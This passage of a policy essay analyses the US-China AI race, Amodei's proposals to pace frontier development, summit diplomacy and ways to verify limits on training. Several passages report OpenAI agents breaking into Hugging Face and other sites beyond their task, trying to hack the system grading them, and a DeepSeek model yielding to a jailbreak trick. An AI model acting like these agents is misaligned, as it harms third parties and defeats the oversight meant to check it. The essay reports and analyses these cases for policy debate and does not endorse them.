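Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the threat works as intended. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and America refuses to back down, which makes a dangerous confrontation two-thirds as likely as success. Not all of these confrontations would end in a major war, and the figures are only one researcher's judgement.

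James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the first step. He thinks no one will be able to use AGI to disarm a nuclear power. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into a port. If he is right, a country could lose the race and still be safe from conquest, so it would have less reason to take extreme measures.

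Leaders will act on their own beliefs, though, which may differ from Fearon's. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might tempt a state into a preventive war over AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find the risk highest when leaders believe AI will be very powerful. This is a problem for MAIM, which works only if both governments think superintelligence would be decisive, because that belief would also give them their best reason for war. Mueller therefore advises America not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, but he notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

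### A closing window, and Taiwan

A large American lead could frighten Beijing into acting while it still can. Mueller compares this situation to Japan's in 1941. America cut off Japan's oil that summer, leaving it with at most about two years' supply. Japan's leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they attacked in December because waiting looked worse. American chip controls similarly withhold something China needs to keep up and cannot yet make in large quantities. But China's army and economy can run without the best AI chips, so Beijing is far less desperate than Tokyo was.

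The obvious flashpoint is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American AI depends on. China could stop those chips from reaching America, but it could not simply seize the plants and run them, because they need foreign machines, parts and expertise, and fighting might wreck them. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly accept a loss if its rival lost more. American export controls reduce what China would lose, since it already gets few of the best chips. Its economy would still suffer enormously, because its factories use many other chips from Taiwan.

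Hendrycks and colleagues want America to make more of its own advanced chips, so that an invasion of Taiwan would harm America less. In the long run, this would make Taiwan's plants a less tempting target. But it would also give Beijing another deadline, because an attack would achieve less once the American plants opened.

Attacking Taiwan would be a poor way to stop a nearly finished American project, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. It would make sense only if Beijing saw the danger a year or more ahead. A war that began for older reasons, such as a Taiwanese move towards independence, seems more likely to involve AI. Either side might then attack the other's data centres to weaken its economy or army. Delaney thinks strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting.

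China could also avoid being left behind without sabotage. Mueller suggests that it might let America reach AGI first, then copy the technology and try to put it to better use. Stealing a finished model would narrow the gap. Tighter security at American laboratories protects America's lead, but if it leaves China with no way to catch up, sabotage becomes more attractive.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

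Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. America and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would watch the other closely and try not to fall far behind. They would also disperse and protect their data centres and prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered diseases. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly calls for America to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes.

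These plans are less provocative, but Mazarr's depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as he expects, in many small steps, none of which would give either side total superiority. If he is wrong and one country pulls far ahead, its well-protected data centres will make it harder to stop, and everyone else will have only its promises to protect them. MAIM is the better plan if there is a fairly sudden breakthrough and Mazarr's is better otherwise, but nobody yet knows which to expect.

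### What Washington and Beijing think

Neither government seemed to think in terms of MAIM when Mazarr wrote in early 2026. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese thinking described a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 fits that description.

Washington's public position has not moved closer to MAIM since then. President Trump's November 2025 order for the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, compared the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). A government that accepted MAIM would be telling its rival that it did not intend to win in that sense.

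States do not need a doctrine to take the milder measures. They already spy on foreign laboratories and use cyberattacks against one another, but they have no agreement about where this should stop. If an intelligence explosion began soon, the two governments would have to work out their red lines while it was happening.

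## Amodei's proposals for a democratic lead and a slower pace

A country that is ahead could choose to slow down even if no rival threatened to sabotage it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gradually came to support this idea. In 2024 he wanted democracies to build powerful AI quickly and get well ahead of everyone else. By September 2026 he wanted them to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China.

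### The entente strategy and Tegmark's reply

Most of Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is about the good AI could do, such as curing diseases, but it also proposes what he calls an "entente" strategy for democracies. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI fast, and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the offer and giving up the contest. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies stayed as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

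Aschenbrenner had proposed a similar deal four months earlier, and he and Amodei both compared their offers to Atoms for Peace. A coalition's promise would be slightly easier to believe than America's alone. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that the chip industry depends on, and they could object if America broke its word, though this protection would last only as long as America needed the two countries.

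Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied later that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He thinks engineers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. Tegmark wants America and China each to stop their own companies from building AGI until they can show that it is controllable. Meanwhile the companies could build narrower tools, such as software that helps design drugs. Neither government would have to trust the other much, since each would be protecting itself from its own companies.

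If an AGI built soon had a 90% chance of escaping control, whoever built it, then who won the race would matter in only 10% of cases, but if the chance were 5%, it would matter in 95%. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His disagreement with Tegmark is therefore less about China than about whether companies can learn to control these systems while competing to build them.

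### A lead as a way to buy time

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei agreed that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down by law. He proposed using export controls to build a lead first. If America were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that time on making its systems safe. Aschenbrenner had used the same figures. Amodei admitted that "it may be futile".

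He developed this idea in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay on the dangers of AI. He argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. Amodei worried most that the Chinese Communist Party might use AI to seize power, but he also worried that democratic governments and AI companies might do so. He wanted democracies to rule out AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda against their own citizens. He conceded that the people most likely to suffer from the party's use of AI were the Chinese, so his case, like Aschenbrenner's, is partly about repression inside China.

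In May 2026 Anthropic described two possible scenarios for the contest by 2028. In the first, America has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match a 2028 American breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world relies on American AI, and Washington can use its lead to press Beijing for cooperation.

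In the second scenario, America has failed to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster in its factories and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there. Chinese hackers also get into more of the world's infrastructure.

Anthropic argues that a close race would also make AI less safe, because companies would rush their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. It says a large lead offers the best prospects for talking to China about safety. Neither scenario includes an American system escaping control, or China trying to stop America before its lead grew. Critics of racing point to these as the main dangers, so omitting them makes a large lead look safer than it might be.

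### Why Amodei decided to slow down

The May paper did not propose a slowdown. Over the following months, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research (Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026.

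He gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he thinks this research could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. There is some outside evidence of the acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

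His other reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked, the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally disobedient and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

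Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Now he thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to stop training models. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts roughly the access that its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
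2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need their governments' help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian states.** Democratic governments seek agreements with China and others, as far as they can verify compliance.

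The evaluators make the other two steps more practical, because a company or government will not slow down for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals have slowed down too.

### How much slowing a lead can pay for

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

Suppose America would reach some level of capability in January and China in October, nine months later. If America delays itself by 12 months and China carries on at the same pace, China still arrives in October and America the following January. China is now three months ahead. The general rule is:

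new lead = old lead − American delay + any delay this causes in China

The last term matters because Chinese companies learn from American ones. They distil American models, read about promising methods, and buy training data for less a few months after American laboratories have bought it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, who slows down if the leader does.

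| Delay caused in China | China arrives | America arrives | America's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | October | January | −3 months |
| 3 months | January | January | 0 |
| 6 months | April | January | 3 months |

ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind America and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work, so following saves it about seven months. If China lost all of that benefit in the example, America would still be four months ahead after its year-long delay. This is the best case for America, because Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models.

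The form of the slowdown also matters. If American companies kept improving their models but delayed each release by six months, China would have less to learn from and the real American lead might grow. But the delay would not address Amodei's first worry, about models that companies use internally to build the next ones. Companies can also make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers can harvest by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, America's lead should grow, but an American slowdown would hold China back less because Chinese progress would depend less on American progress.

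Forethought's Avi Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the limit is too strict, because America's main advantage is its compute, about nine times China's, rather than a research lead of a few months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. At that speed, America could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. Slowing down might also delay progress less than it seems to, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

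This argument is reassuring if AI progress is fairly steady. But in an intelligence explosion, a rival three months ahead of America would have better AI researchers, which could outweigh its shortage of chips.

The limit creates a problem for Amodei's plan. He thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so their lead alone cannot provide all the time he wants. Either America would have to lengthen its lead, which he thinks tighter controls and better security could do over three to five years, or China would have to slow down as well.

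### What Part 2 proposes

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November 2026, outlines an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed auditors, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules to pace development more generally. Under these rules, the government could block a new model, including one used only inside a company, if the company's safety measures had not kept up with the model's abilities.

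The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Companies would not be allowed to use a significantly better model to help build its successors for the model's first 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend that period. This would give companies time to study each model before it influenced the next one, and it would delay each increase in research speed.

Anthropic also voluntarily postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would experiment with a 14-day waiting period. The postponement probably matters less than the waiting period, although the press concentrated on it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait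 throughout a period of rapid progress, AI as good as the best human AI researchers would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

Amodei's proposed two-month waiting period is well within the American lead, and so well within his limit. Lifland objects that the limit rules out what safety requires. He expects that learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, and no plausible lead is that long. He proposes that America pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, America would resume at the slowest pace that kept it ahead.

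Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded safe AI was impossible. But if safe AI is possible and takes ten years to develop, his limit would force America to choose between building powerful AI unsafely and reaching an agreement with China.

### Altman, Musk, Trump and Beijing

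The heads of rival companies welcomed the September essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said his company would also accept embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. None of these statements committed a company to a particular speed.

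Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump rejected a slowdown, calling efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Amodei's limit is meant to prevent that, but applying it requires knowing the size of the lead, and estimates range from about three months to more than a year. If America slowed by nine months because it thought it was nine months ahead, but was really only three months ahead, China could end up six months ahead. A cautious government would have to plan around the lower estimates, which leave little room to slow down. According to Amodei, the White House recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators later that month, so Trump's refusal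 did not cover every part of the plan.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also objected, complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", KPBS reported. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Months earlier, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article in the Western publication The Decoder, had similarly criticised him for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that walled themselves off from autocracies.

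The charge is partly fair. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while America denies it the chips it needs to keep up. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks how such cooperation would look from Beijing. Amodei could answer that China would benefit from a slower race even in second place, since an escaped American system would endanger Chinese people too. But to accept this, a Chinese official would have to believe that America would use the extra time for safety rather than to make its lead permanent. Falcucci's letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests talking about what both countries stand to lose instead of the threat from China.

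Other countries complain instead that a plan made by America, its allies and China could leave most of them out. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that a body with wider membership work with the United Nations to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Amodei's limit makes sense only if falling behind China would be very bad. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that China's projects will risk the losses of control that American companies are "carefully preventing". He adds that even if China avoids them, it will be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

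Bauschard agrees that America should not stop while China continues, but calls the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not say which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. Even with a better model, a country would still have to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units that will use the drones. China's strength in manufacturing makes Amodei's drone example more plausible, but it also means that a lead in models would be only part of the danger.

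Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that China's AI will obey China. This objection is less convincing, because Amodei considers both possibilities in the same sentence. The weaker part of that sentence is his claim about American companies, since his main example of AI out of control came from OpenAI.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are less careful. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures mostly concern misuse by customers, and do not show that a Chinese company would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

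Amodei's passage does not show that China would choose to dominate democracies, even if a lead made it able to. China's conduct abroad gives reason to fear for Taiwan, but much weaker reason to fear for distant countries. If a Chinese lead would mainly endanger Taiwan and people in China, that would still be a serious harm, but preventing it would justify a smaller risk of disaster than preventing worldwide conquest would.

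### Who should set the pace

Amodei also has a commercial interest in these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the dangers of commercial competition, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company raised $81 billion from the sale in November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. A rule that slowed everyone down might suit the leader, as tighter chip controls would.

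In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators could do much about this. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because governments can impose serious penalties on banks. The evaluators in Amodei's plan had no such power behind them. Part 2 partly answers this objection by proposing that the government be able to block dangerous models. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), it also opposes using federal law to stop states from passing stricter laws, and says that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect its profits would be unlikely to ask for these measures. But until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic decides for itself how much delay is enough.

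In his book *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, also wants America to build a lead and use it for safety. The government would have to enforce a slowdown on companies that did not want one. That would stop a careless company from gaining at a careful one's expense, but the plan would depend on who was president when the time came to slow down. An administration could spend years building the lead for safety, and its successor could then use it to go faster.

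## The talks between the American and Chinese governments

Amodei's plan ends with an agreement between democracies and China. The American and Chinese governments discussed AI at three summits in 2026, and by early December they had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about accidents, but not to limit anything. Because each government can still retaliate against the other, these talks are weak evidence of how either would treat a defeated rival, but they are better evidence of whether both would accept a joint slowdown.

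### The talks before the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the pledge, but it included no way to check whether either side kept it. They probably gave up little by making it, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision.

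In July 2025 China published a plan for global AI governance, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The plan encourages countries to share open models, help poorer states build data centres and develop common ways of testing for risks. It does not limit what a government or company may build. A year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China has a commercial interest in this diplomacy because its partners are likely to buy Chinese AI.

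President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed working together on AI guardrails. When reporters asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026)). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon after the visit that only the Chinese government had announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI.

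### Washington, September 2026

The American government made the more practical proposal. On 20 September, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trade negotiators ran the first round of talks on AI, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this is an advantage because the trade teams meet often and already have a stable channel. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about safety.

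Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but they cover all kinds of AI. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

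The incident channel could be useful. OpenAI's agents have broken into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington would assure Beijing that the United States was not attacking if such agents got into Chinese infrastructure. A hotline would let American officials explain within minutes. But a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation, so Chinese officials would also need evidence, such as the agents' logs.

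Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has said what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. It is also unclear who would answer. A trade official, a general and an AI engineer would each need different information and could make different decisions.

Trump ruled out a slowdown as Xi left. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop American progress because America was so far ahead (CBS News). Xi had taken a more measured tone and said that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. This is weak evidence that Xi is the more cautious leader, because the country that is behind gains most from restraint. The Soviet Union was behind in 1946 when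 it proposed that America destroy its atomic bombs.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

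Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always stays under human control. The account omits military AI, model testing and the incident channel. It also omits chip controls, although America's new rule on renting chips abroad took effect that day (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to the rule.

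Bessent gave a fuller account on American television the next day. He said both presidents agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The narrower 2024 promise about nuclear weapons has firmer support because both governments put it in writing.

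KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that on 20 November Trump also announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He had told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", though he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. In Shenzhen, Trump had said that America opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

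| Subject | Who has confirmed it | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Whether it can decide anything |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | What an incident is, who answers, what each must disclose |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account | What control requires |
| A human in major military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Which operations are major, what the human must do |
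| Joint guardrails | Trump, to reporters | Everything |
| Sharing methods of testing models | Bessent, as an expectation | Which tests and models |

The military understanding could mean very little. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of 50 targets takes part in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

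The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there and hopes to win support for its proposed Manchester Compact on common AI standards at a summit in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thinks Xi's goal at all three summits was to prolong the talks. That may be true of trade, where Beijing benefits from the current truce. On AI, both governments have chosen measures that require almost no sacrifice, and neither has given up a model, a weapon or a chip. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to allow talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the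 foreseeable future".

### Rules for AI companies

China has stricter national rules for its AI companies than America does. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion have had to assess the service's security and register it with the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under a technical standard from 2024, companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of ordinary questions.

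The list of risks begins with political offences, such as encouraging people to overthrow the socialist system. The tests cover what a model tells its users, not whether it would deceive its developers or escape their control. The registration rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally, which is where an intelligence explosion would probably begin. Chinese officials do know about these dangers. A national safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers the risks that people lose control of AI or use it to help make weapons, but companies do not have to follow it.

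In October 2023 Biden ordered American developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. Federal experts test some models before release under voluntary agreements, but no federal law requires companies to get approval first.

California's law, in force since January 2026, addresses the dangers of superintelligence more directly than the Chinese registration rules do. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. They must also summarize the risks from models they use internally and send those summaries to the state. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which these companies could easily afford. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

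The Chinese government could probably limit AI at home faster than the American government could, because Chinese companies already submit their services for approval and have little hope of winning a lawsuit against the state. But foreigners would find it harder to confirm a Chinese limit than an American one, because secrets get out less easily in China.

### Open models, weapons and surveillance

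Most of China's best models are open-weight, which makes them easier to misuse. Anyone who downloads one can train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Beijing's 2025 plan and Trump's AI Action Plan both encourage open release, and American companies such as Amazon publish open models too. Neither government has set a level of capability above which a company must keep its weights secret. The two governments could sensibly discuss such a limit in their talks, since criminals can use a Chinese open model to attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones.

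Frudd reported that Bessent blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attack that Americans see. OpenAI's agents are clear counterexamples. Cheap open models help attackers, but the best American models are better at hacking, and companies have not always kept them under control.

Neither military has shown much restraint. China's military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. On 30 September 2026, days after Xi's visit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand America's use of AI and drones. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. About 60 countries, including America, endorsed principles for military AI in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, 35 countries signed a similar declaration in Spain, but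 America and China did not.

China's record on surveillance is much worse than America's. Police in Xinjiang combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to select people for investigation, and sent some of them to detention camps. American agencies also collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, and immigration officers use software that combines government records to find people to deport.

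The largest difference between the two countries is that Americans can publicly refuse their government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued. A Chinese company that did the same would take a far greater risk. But one company's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon could still turn to other suppliers.

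### How inspectors could check a limit on training

An agreement to slow down would probably cap the number of operations that a developer could use to train a model. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, one chip performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year. The number of chips needed to break the limit is therefore

chips = limit ÷ (1.26 × 10²² × years of training).

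With about 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip, including cooling, the results are:

| Limit on operations | Chips to break it in a year | Chips to break it in three months | Power for the one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 320 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 32,000 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 320,000 | 110 MW |

A foreign government would probably find a secret 110-megawatt data centre, which would use as much electricity as about 90,000 American homes, but it could not spot 80 chips in an office basement by satellite. A higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it also allows more dangerous models. Newer chips do more work than the H100, so anyone cheating would need fewer of them.

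Inspectors would have several jobs:

1. **Counting chips.** Each country would declare its data centres, and inspectors would compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records. Smuggled chips and those that Chinese factories have already made would be the hardest to trace.
2. **Looking for hidden sites.** They would use satellite images, electricity records, spies and informers.
3. **Checking what the declared chips are doing.** Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep copies of the model and its training data. Inspectors would then repeat a short piece of the training. If the result did not match the fingerprint, the developer had lied about the work.
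4. **Protecting secrets.** They would repeat the training on a computer that both countries trusted and that never left the site, so that nobody could steal the model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to get past all six. If three independent methods each missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight. But Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

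Each government would also suspect the other's equipment. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown mechanisms. Americans would be just as wary of a monitoring device made by Huawei. The two countries would probably have to design the devices together and let each side take samples apart.

China has let international inspectors into its chemical plants since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. America has too, but its law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. AI laboratories have more valuable secrets than most chemical plants, so both governments would be more reluctant to open them.

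### Whether a country could win by cheating

Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty would be unstable because a country that secretly got three months ahead could win. Whether he is right depends on how long the cheat needs and how quickly inspectors would notice. Gan's estimates range from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.7 months after two years. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding a violation each month (an invented figure), the cheat's chance of escaping notice would be 0.8 raised to the number of months:

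| Time the cheat needs | Chance of escaping notice |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% |
| 5.7 months | 28% |
| 8.6 months | 15% |
| 12 months | 7% |

A ruthless government might well take the chance if it had to avoid detection for only three months, Aschenbrenner's figure, but it would nearly always fail if it needed 12. Better inspections would help even in the three-month case, since a 40% monthly chance of detection would cut the government's chance of escaping notice from 51% to 22%.

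Detection helps only if the honest country still has time to respond. It could keep its chips and staff ready to resume training, which would remove most of the advantage of cheating, but evidence found in the final weeks of the race would come too late. The two governments would also need to agree in advance on what counted as proof. Otherwise the accused country could spend months denying everything, as Moscow did about its biological weapons.

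The two governments could gain time by agreeing to stop well short of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper from MIRI, proposes a limit of 10²⁴ operations on training and monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach the limit. Anyone who broke the agreement would start far from superintelligence, but the leading companies would have to stop training models like their current ones. Neither government has shown any willingness to consider that.

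Progress in algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that now takes a year to train on 8,000 chips could be trained in the same time on about 350 chips three years from now. MIRI would restrict research on better algorithms for this reason, but individual researchers are much harder to monitor than data centres.

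Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strong against a long pause just short of superintelligence, but weak against a shorter one that begins earlier. He also assumes that a government would want to cheat if it thought it could win, but Roussel and colleagues found that it might not want to if it feared a disaster enough.

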